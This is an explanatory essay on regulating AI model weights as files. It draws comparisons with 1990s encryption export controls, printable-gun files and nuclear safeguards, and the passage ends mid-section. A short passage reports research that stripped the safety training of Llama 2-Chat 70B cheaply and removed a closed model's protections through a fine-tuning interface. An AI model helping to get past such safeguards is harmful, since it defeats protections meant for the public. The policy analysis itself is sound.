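# Can AI model weights be regulated as files, and does regulating them push development into secrecy?

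## What model weights are, and what it means to control them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Developers store them in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), while copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Governments have tried to control the file by requiring export licences, issuing orders to single companies and proposing limits on public release. People disagree about whether such control can keep a capability away from anyone and whether it pushes developers into secrecy.

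### Weights, training and running a model

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The computer converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are useless. Training measures how badly the model predicted a stretch of real text, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators use it as a rough stand-in for capability. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic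 risk in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. To run the model, an operator loads them into the memory of specialised processors and repeats the calculation for each new token. The holder of the file can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means resuming the training on a small new set of examples. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that this takes far less compute than the original run. An inspector can learn almost nothing from reading the file, because it holds numbers, with no passage that a regulator could strike out.

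An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and training code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and anyone else who uses the model does so through a hosted service. Bengio and colleagues divide access into seven steps. The most closed step is a model that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. The next three are models that users reach through one application, models that other people's software can call through an application programming interface (API), and models that customers may fine-tune through an API without receiving the weights. The last three steps allow downloads, first of the weights alone, as with Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, then of the weights, data and code under a licence that limits their use, and finally of the same package without limits.

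Many people call all downloadable models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The omission does little to help a government contain a capability, because users can run and modify the model without the missing data or code.

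### The size of the file

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large a file of weights can be. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same thing as weights) in a 4-bit format. The figures in the middle column below are calculated from exactly 4 bits per weight, and those in the right-hand column from the actual download size, which *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives as 1.56 terabytes.

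| | At 4 bits per weight | Actual download |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 terabytes | 1.56 terabytes |
| Time to send at 1 gigabit a second | 11,200 seconds, about 3 hours | 12,480 seconds, about 3½ hours |
| 141-gigabyte processors needed to hold it | 9.9, so 10 | 11.1, so 12 |

According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the real file is larger at least partly because Moonshot AI left some components out of the 4-bit compression, including the attention layers and the vision part. The processor in the last row is the H200, which NVIDIA lists as having 141 gigabytes of memory.

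Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, shows that only 104 billion parameters are used to produce any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all the weights must be in memory. A machine with eight H200 processors has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the file, so *Kimi-K3* (2026), the recipe for vLLM, a program that serves models, spreads the weights over two such machines. Fitting the weights in memory is only the minimum, and Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more processors. The requirement falls as hardware improves. The same recipe needs only eight of NVIDIA's newer GB300 processors.

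So the file is easy to copy but harder to use. A person with a good internet connection can download it in an afternoon but lacks the hardware to run it. The need for hardware limits use less than it appears to, because other companies run the model and sell access to it. On the day Kimi K3 was released, Willison found seven providers selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot AI's own price. The hardware obstacle also applies only to the biggest models, and open-weight models vary widely in size. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others.

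### Five routes by which a capability spreads

A capability can pass from one developer to other people through public download, leak or theft, distillation, hosted access, or independent development. Only downloads, leaks and thefts transfer the weights file itself.

A rule about files applies most directly to public downloads, because someone has to decide to post the weights, and a government can forbid that or require a licence for it. Theft is already illegal, but a rule can require the developer to guard the file. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

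Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model acquires some of the original's ability while the original's weights stay where they are, so a ban on exporting the weight file does not restrict distillation. Limits on who may query the original model, and how much, might restrict it.

Hosted access also leaves the file in place. A customer abroad sends requests to a server and gets answers, so a government that wants to stop this needs a rule about services or customers. Toh and Jain note that the host can monitor usage, cap it, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model altogether. In one experiment they cite, researchers still managed to remove a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning interface, but a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access.

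Independent development means that another developer trains a comparable model with its own data and processors. Restrictions on chips may slow this down, but restrictions on someone else's weights can do so only by denying that developer a starting point.

One route can also lead to another. When an independent developer abroad publishes its weights, the public can again download weights from a place where the first government has no authority. CSET names DeepSeek in China, TII in the United Arab Emirates and Mistral AI in France as foreign developers of capable open models. It adds that open models may weaken controls on chips, because anyone who downloads one gets the product of a training run that someone else paid for.

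### Why nobody can recall a public release

A downloaded copy of a model works without renewal or a connection to the developer, and it can be copied as well as the original can. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual wrongdoers. It does not stop determined ones, who look for a copy that somebody kept or posted elsewhere. A developer can fix a fault for every user at once in a model it hosts, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

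The licence still applies after the download, but it doesn't control how the model is used in practice. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used in Chinese military work anyway.

Copies also change as users fine-tune them, merge them with other models, compress them to run on cheaper machines and upload the results, and the developer may not know about any of it. Tests of the original model are then a poor guide to how the modified versions behave. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than 200 dollars of compute. Developers can make such tampering harder. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data makes a model ten times more resistant to tampering than defences added after training do, though it may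 also weaken useful abilities. Developers have to apply all these defences before release, and none of them lets a developer recall a copy.

How much it matters that a release can't be undone depends on the harm. If a government is worried about a rival catching up, a released model loses most of its importance once better ones are common. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen on the day of its release could still do so ten years later.

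### Export control in plain terms

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. The main US rules for commercial items, including those with military uses, are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. A licence is the government's permission for a particular export.

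BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include any transmission out of the United States and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to that person's country of nationality. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons are exempt. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology laboratories among the usual applicants for licences. According to University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the reasoning is that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The deemed-export definition leaves out object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. People don't write a weights file the way they write source code, but it is not a program in the ordinary sense either. The legal category a government chooses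 for weights therefore determines whether giving them to a foreign colleague in the United States counts as an export.

Under the exclusion for published material in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it further. Posting it on a public website is enough, according to *Publicly Available*, a page from SLAC, an American national laboratory. There are exceptions, including certain encryption software. The exclusion has an odd effect on weights, because sending a controlled file privately to one foreign company would require a licence, while sending a file that anyone can already download for free generally would not. British law has a similar exemption, but HEECA's *When are items "decontrolled"?* (2022), guidance on export control in higher education,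 warns that intending to publish is not enough to qualify, and that exporting controlled technology before publication may break the law.

Foreign availability means that a comparable product exists outside the controlling state's reach. If the state restricts such a product anyway, the domestic supplier loses a customer and the customer loses very little. This is a strong argument against restricting a model that has a foreign equivalent on a public website. Its weakness emerges from Bengio and colleagues' discussion of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each release may add an acceptable amount of risk compared with the one before, but a long series of them may still add up to a large increase. A government that always defers to what is available elsewhere would miss this cumulative increase.

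### The containment claim and the secrecy claim

The containment claim is that controlling the weights file keeps a capability from the people a government wants to deny it to, for long enough to be useful. The claim allows for eventual failure, since a control that held a rival back for two years could be worth having even if the rival then caught up. Sceptics reply that a file can be copied in hours and that distillation, hosted access and independent development all bypass the control. The copying objection is strongest once weights are public, and weaker while the only copies are on a developer's guarded servers.

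The secrecy claim is that restricting weights or their release makes developers close, hide or relocate their work. Testing it requires some idea of what developers would have done without the restrictions, which is hard to determine because they have their own reasons for withholding weights. CSET observes, for instance, that users may choose a free open model over paid access to a closed one, which reduces the revenue that funds development. A developer that closes its models after a new rule takes effect may be responding to the rule or protecting its revenue.

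Either claim can be true without the other. A control might delay foreign rivals without making domestic laboratories less open, or it might frighten researchers out of publishing without delaying anyone.

"Secrecy" is itself a loose word, and people use it for four different things:

- Withheld weights: everybody knows that the model exists, and the public may use it through a service, but nobody outside the developer can download it.
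- Unpublished methods: the developer does not explain how it made the model. This can go together with open weights. Meta has released Llama models with the code for running them and without the code for training them.
- Undisclosed internal deployment: the developer uses a model in its own work, before or without a public release, and does not tell outsiders.
- Development hidden from the state: the government does not know that the work is going on, or does not know where.

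These need to be discussed separately because a rule may aim at one and risk another. The whole purpose of a licence requirement for closed models is to keep weights withheld, so a critic who counts every withheld file as damage mistakes that purpose for a side effect. A company can also publish nothing and still report fully to its government. Development hidden from the state would be much more serious for a regulator, because inspections and reporting duties work only on known projects. It is also the hardest of the four to document, and a lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

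Four questions make it possible to compare one control with another, whether its object is a weights file, an encryption program or a centrifuge:

1. What exactly did the government control: the file, its publication, a service, the equipment or the knowledge behind it?
2. Which routes stayed open?
3. Whom did the control delay, and for how long?
4. Did the work close, move or hide, and would it have done so anyway?

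## Encryption software and printable gun files under United States arms export law

In the 1990s, Americans needed a licence to send encryption programs abroad, under the law that governed exports of fighter aircraft. In 2013 the State Department applied the same law to design files for a printable pistol. Both were small files that anyone could copy and that worked on cheap equipment, so they are close precedents for a control on model weights. The files spread in both cases. The record for encryption is more mixed than the usual verdict that the controls failed, because the ordinary products most people used had weak encryption for years.

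### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only the holder of a key can read. After the Second World War nearly all its users were governments and armed forces, and the United States put all cryptography on its munitions list, whatever its purpose. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains what this meant for exporters. A company exporting a munition had to name the final customer and get a separate licence, which could take months. The Commerce Department handled goods with both civilian and military uses, and it considered whether foreign suppliers would make the sale if it refused. The munitions law had no such test, so the State Department could block a sale even when the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere.

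The export controls on encryption were meant to protect American eavesdropping. A State Department official quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) said that the spread of cryptographic products would help foreign intelligence targets keep information from the United States. He mentioned battlefield communications, terrorists and drug smugglers.

The United States government first tried to control research on cryptography. In the 1970s researchers at IBM and in universities began to publish serious work in the field. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA. According to Diffie and Landau, officials then realised that they could still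 control which products companies sold, even if they could not control what researchers published.

### The 40-bit limit

The strength of a well-designed cipher depends on the length of its key, since every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could find the right one in about a month. The American government's civilian standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56-bit keys. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many of these, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years.

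The agencies also made a concession. An interception system has a fraction of a second to check whether a message is worth keeping, which it can't do if the message is encrypted, even weakly. Forty-bit encryption on even a few per cent of the world's traffic would have been a serious obstacle to interception.

The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened products sold in the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Designers had to build encryption into a product from the start, and a second, stronger version for the home market cost money. Foreign customers would also see that they were getting the inferior version. Many companies therefore had good reason to sell one weak version everywhere.

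### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. The program appeared on the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated him for more than a year before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the book. Diffie and Landau suspect that this is why the investigation ended, though the grand jury gave no reasons.

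In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) issued *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list. The new rules drew the same line between paper and disk. Printed source code needed no licence, while the same code on a floppy disk did, though officials reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. Posting encryption code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions against transfers abroad. Other software was exempt if it was already public or available from foreign sources, but the government denied both exemptions to encryption.

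PGP's source code was short enough to export in print, which the rules did not restrict, but a model's weights are too long to print. At two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, the 1.56-terabyte download of Kimi K3 would fill about a billion pages.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. It was partly a protest against regulations that controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a fixed-length output that is hard to reverse. Snuffle's source code, less than four printed pages, showed how to build an encryption system around such a function. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, an English version of the instructions and the academic paper. In 1995, after he had sued, it stopped claiming that the paper needed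 a licence.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the constitutional protection of speech covers source code because programmers write it for each other to read as well as for machines, and cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. A rule that makes an author ask permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts accept only with strict safeguards. The export rules let officials refuse permission whenever an export seemed contrary to national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied once they referred an application to the President, and no court could review the decision.

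The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can operate a machine directly. The majority answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that this would not justify licensing speech. Judge Nelson dissented because he thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech. He wrote that a few academics discuss the code, but nearly everyone else wants it to keep messages secret.

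Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing code but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the constitution protects source code, and that what the code can do matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would then have to prove that the harm was real and that the regulation would reduce it directly and materially.

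Neither Junger nor Bernstein got a final decision on the controls. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court because the rules had changed. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion. It then dismissed the appeal in April 2000, again after a rule change, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the courts as split across these two cases and a third, Karn's, which also went back to a lower court. The Bernstein opinion has had no binding force since the court withdrew it, though people often cite it as having settled that code is speech.

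### The 1999 survey of foreign products

While these cases were in the courts, the software industry was arguing that foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. Its best evidence came from Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999). *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. In December 1997 the count had been 656 products from 29 countries. The researchers started from a database that a security company had kept since 1993. They looked for new products through newsgroups, mailing lists, trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of them by searching the web.

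At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES. Many of these relied on American work. At least 123 products used Triple DES, which applies the American government's standard three times, and at least 36 used Blowfish, which the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier had designed. Foreign companies could write their own software from published descriptions of the ciphers. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposed the controls, added that some strong ciphers, such as IDEA, had come from other countries.

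Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the five authors worked for the security-software company Network Associates. The survey also counted products without measuring how widely they were used, so a product with ten customers counted the same as one with ten million. Hoffman and colleagues themselves cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets, that some foreign products were weaker than their labels claimed, and that customers had no way to detect this.

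They also report that the controls clearly helped Brokat, a German firm that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. According to a committee that advised the Commerce Department, Brokat grew to 250 employees in about four years and took half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the advantage had carried over to the rest of its software.

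If the controls had created the foreign encryption industry, it might have shrunk after they ended. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They found 546 products from outside the United States, fewer than in the first count, and almost none were on the old list. The drop fits that explanation, but the market had changed so much that the two totals are hardly comparable.

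### The relaxation of 1996 to 2000

The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in steps. In 1996 a National Research Council committee reported to Congress that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm and that DES products should be easy to export. Many of the committee's members had served in government and held security clearances. The table follows Diffie and Landau's chronology.

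| Date | What American companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with approved ciphers and keys of up to 40 bits, after a quick review |
| 1997–1998 | DES products (56 bits), if the company promised to develop a way of recovering users' keys |
| September 1998 | Products with keys of up to 56 bits, more freely and without that promise |
| January 2000 | Any key length to non-government customers, after one technical review |
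| July 2000 | Most products to the European Union and several other allies without a licence, including to governments |

By the time 56-bit encryption became exportable, customers wanted 128-bit. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (January 2000) still required licences for sales to many foreign governments and kept the restrictions on seven states, including Iran and North Korea. But to export source code that was free to the public, an author now only had to email the bureau a copy or the web address. The bureau also said that posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowledge of a prohibited export.

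Diffie and Landau give several reasons why the United States loosened its export controls on encryption. Internet commerce needed strong encryption. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and the administration preferred to change the rules itself. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would stay insecure as long as the controls discouraged companies from securing it. A growing share of software also came from loose groups of programmers in many countries, so there was no single manufacturer to whom officials could refuse a licence. If an American operating system was exported with its source code but without encryption, foreign programmers could add the encryption themselves.

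### Did the encryption controls fail?

United States export controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined users abroad, who by the mid-1990s could download PGP, buy a foreign product or write a program from a published paper.

Diffie and Landau nevertheless conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Their judgement carries some weight because they opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser ones. They argue that the controls prevented encryption that people would use without thinking about it, because it came switched on in the products they already had. An agency collecting messages in bulk had most reason to fear this kind of encryption. The joint study of 1996 similarly found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software.

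It is uncertain how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was also hard to add to communication systems and expensive to introduce, and it brought little benefit until most people had it. American companies could always sell strong encryption at home, but few customers bought it. The controls probably delayed encryption in ordinary products by several years in the 1990s, when demand was growing. It is hard to say what they prevented in earlier decades, when there were few civilian buyers anywhere.

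The weak versions also outlasted the rules. To let American software communicate with exported software, programmers had built "export-grade" modes with 512-bit RSA keys into the protocol that protects web connections. RSA keys differ from the cipher keys described above because an attacker breaks one by splitting a large number into its two prime factors. By 2015, that was practical for a 512-bit number. Nobody had needed the export modes since 2000, and according to *Attack of the week* (2015), a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, experts believed almost no servers still offered them.

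On 3 March 2015, researchers announced the FREAK attack, which Censys' *The FREAK Attack* credits to Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues in Paris. An attacker between a browser and a server changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server sent back a 512-bit key, which many popular browsers accepted even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then factor the key and read or alter the traffic. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that the attack worked against a server connected with an Australian state's online election, which began less than two weeks after the announcement.

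A second attack that year, Logjam, used the same method against Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing keys. After a week of calculation for one set of 512-bit parameters, an attacker could break any connection that used them in about a minute, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same set. About 8 per cent of the million most popular sites with secure connections were vulnerable.

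Programmers share the blame for FREAK, since a correctly written browser would have refused the weak key, but that key existed only because of the export rules. A licence requirement for model weights would create this danger only if developers responded by making deliberately weakened models for export.

There is little sign that the export rules drove cryptographers underground, and the best-known defiance of the rules consisted of publishing. According to Diffie and Landau, most researchers simply ignored the law. Junger, however, said in a statement that Bernstein's lawyers gave the court that he had held back work for fear of the regulations. Software companies told the National Research Council that they kept their complaints to themselves because they depended on the officials who granted licences. The 1992 agreement also favoured secrecy in one respect, since the only two ciphers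 it approved were trade secrets of RSA Data Security. Some business moved abroad, as Brokat's did.

### Printable gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while it decided whether they were technical data under the arms regulations. The group complied, but by its own count people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites.

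Export law gave the department no power over Americans who printed the gun at home. As with encryption, the department treated posting a file on an open website as exporting it. The group asked for a ruling on which of its files needed a licence, and officials took about two years to answer.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the following year the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit voted two to one not to suspend the control while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech. It reasoned that if the group was allowed to post the files and later lost, they would stay online for good, but if it was wrongly barred from posting them, it could still do so after winning. A government could use the same argument to defend a ban on releasing model weights. The argument is strongest when nobody has yet posted the file, but copies of the pistol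 files had already been circulating for three years when the court ruled.

In 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let the group publish and to pay nearly 40,000 dollars of its legal costs. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement on 31 July, the day before the planned release. By then the files had been online for several days. Wilson began selling copies by post to customers inside the United States, which export law did not prevent.

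A rule of January 2020 moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The exclusion for published material would have freed any gun file posted online from control, so the Commerce Department added an exception to § 734.7, the section that contains the exclusion. A posted file remains controlled if a machine can use it as is to make a firearm, or the frame or receiver that the law treats as the gun itself. The states sued again and delayed the change for these files until 2021.

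People who hide their names now do much of the design work. One online collective formed in 2013, soon after the State Department's letter. Another, Deterrence Dispensed, appeared in 2019, and the main designer of its best-known gun was a man in Germany whose real name became public only after his death in 2021. The timing is consistent with the claim that regulation pushes development into secrecy, but other explanations are possible. German gun laws threatened the designer far more directly than an American export rule did. Websites were also removing gun files under their own policies. Wilson, the only person to whom the American order was certainly addressed, kept working under his own name.

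These designers also published their work. Officials could download the designs like anyone else, but they had nobody to send an order to. Small groups can work this way because designing a printable gun takes only a few enthusiasts and a cheap printer. A company training a frontier model needs a data centre and a great deal of electricity, so a pseudonym would do much less to hide it.

### Where the comparison with weights holds

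The analogy is strongest once a file is public, because nobody can recall released weights, just as nobody could recall PGP. The gun rule is also a legal precedent for using American export regulations to control a file after it has appeared on the internet. Its test, whether a machine can use the file as it stands, would fit weights well. In 2025, however, the Commerce Department chose to exclude published weights from its rule on closed models.

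Model weights differ most from encryption software in how hard they are to recreate. A competent programmer could write a strong cipher from a journal article, so stopping one copy at the border achieved little. A developer that is refused a weights file has to repeat the training, which few can do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures that put about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Gomes notes that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen steeply, but the equipment for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. A guarded weights file is therefore worth more to someone who lacks it than an encryption program was. This extra value shrinks whenever a developer elsewhere trains a comparable model and releases it.

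Gomes argues against restriction. He expects that limits on open weights would drive users to foreign providers and unsupervised systems, where nobody can audit what they do. He draws his evidence from related fields, citing the smuggling of controlled chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Brokat is a closer match, because a control on software did send customers to a supplier outside the controlling state's reach. But those banks could turn to Brokat because strong encryption was cheap to write. Customers who could not get an American model would need a foreign developer that had already paid to train one.

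The two controls may also have different targets. The encryption rules were most effective against casual, widespread use and least effective against determined individuals. A government that restricts weights because a few people might use them to make a weapon is targeting the kind of user the encryption rules were least able to stop. If it wants to slow a rival country's companies, partial success may be enough.

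### Are weights protected speech?

The Ninth Circuit's argument does not easily apply to model weights. It depended on source code being text that people write for other people to read, and nobody reads a weights file. Object code is a closer comparison, but the judges declined in a footnote to give an opinion on it, because Bernstein's case involved none and they had no evidence of anyone using it to communicate. Judge Nelson's objection is also stronger for weights than it was for encryption, because almost everyone who downloads weights wants to run the model.

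Someone defending the release of weights could still make a case. The majority relied on undisputed testimony about how cryptographers work, and AI researchers could testify that they share weights so that others can check their results and study how a model works inside. The Sixth Circuit, which took a broader view of expression than the Ninth, compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read either, and said that a practical function does not cancel protection. But musicians can read a score, whereas researchers learn from weights by running them or analysing them with software. No ruling described here settles the matter, and a court could reasonably go either way.

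If a court extended protection to weights, the government could still restrict them. Under the Sixth Circuit's test, it would have to show that the restriction reduced a real harm, so it would need to prove the containment claim in court. An equally capable foreign model on a public website would be strong evidence against the government, while a long lead held by closed American models would help its case. The Ninth Circuit faulted the encryption rules on procedure as much as on principle, and officials could avoid those faults by setting definite criteria and a firm deadline and by allowing appeals to a judge.

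The research papers and code that accompany a model are easier to classify than its weights. A paper on a training method is plainly speech, and training code is source code of the kind that both courts protected. A government might therefore win the right to license weights and still be unable to stop a laboratory from publishing how it made them. Publishing the method was enough to defeat the control on encryption because a reader needed only a computer to use it, but reproducing a frontier model also requires the data and the processors.

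## Nuclear technology: control of materials, secrecy of knowledge and hidden programmes

People who want governments to control AI often cite nuclear weapons as proof that control can work. The comparison mixes two policies. Inspectors track the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, and governments have also tried to keep bomb designs secret. Tracking materials has worked much better than keeping designs secret. Both policies are hard to apply to model weights, which are a finished product like enriched uranium but can be copied as easily as a design.

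### Counting bomb material

In a nuclear explosion, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. Only a few materials can sustain this reaction, and all are hard to get. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that can sustain it. Enrichment raises that share, for example by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it inside their fuel, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it out.

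The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites around the world. It bases its planning on the "significant quantity", which its 2022 glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for material lost in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the weapon.

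| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a pure compound, 1–3 months from used reactor fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The agency treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as equivalent to the last entry. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so 10 tonnes contains about 70 kg of that isotope.

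The quantities and times determine how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect and how soon. Each site keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements. They also use seals, cameras and samples from the surroundings. A state that removes plutonium has to hide the shortfall, for example by falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another site during the inspection.

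The thresholds are open to question. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can't easily afford. Still, the system covers most of the world. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, apart from the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, only India, Israel and Pakistan had agreements limited to particular facilities and items.

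### The supplier guidelines after India's test

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied without requiring inspections, partly because the two countries had made the deal before the IAEA existed. The United States had supplied heavy water. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) records Kissinger, then secretary of state, calling US safeguards "lousy".

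Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their guidelines in 1978. The guidelines centre on a "trigger list" of nuclear materials, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and related technology. Selling a listed item triggers a requirement for IAEA inspection in the buyer's country.

The suppliers disagreed about how much of a buyer's nuclear programme should be inspected. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted inspectors to cover every nuclear site in the buyer's country. France, which had not signed the NPT and did not want to look like part of a cartel, would accept inspection only of what the supplier had sold. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to argue that this dispute left the group unfinished for more than a decade. The group did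 not meet between 1978 and 1991, and it had no rules for dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying such goods, but it took several years to get other suppliers to restrict even particular items.

Iraq exploited the same gap by buying uncontrolled dual-use equipment and using it to build items on the trigger list. In 1992, after investigators had uncovered the Iraqi programme, the suppliers added a dual-use list and began requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities as a condition of new sales. These changes closed the main gaps, 18 years after India's test.

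The resulting system mostly sets conditions on sales rather than banning them. A buyer that accepts inspectors can usually get the equipment, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) says that its members have denied exports to few NPT countries. The export rule gives inspectors access so that they can check what the buyer does with the equipment.

Nuclear export controls depend on suppliers following them. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the nuclear security non-profit NTI, notes that the group has no formal means of enforcement and that it exempted India from the full inspection requirement in 2008. In 1975, a senior American official wrote that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

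### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

American law treats nuclear knowledge much more strictly than it treated encryption. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without any official decision. On the government's reading, it can include something a private citizen works out from library books. Under the export rules, by contrast, publication generally frees information from control.

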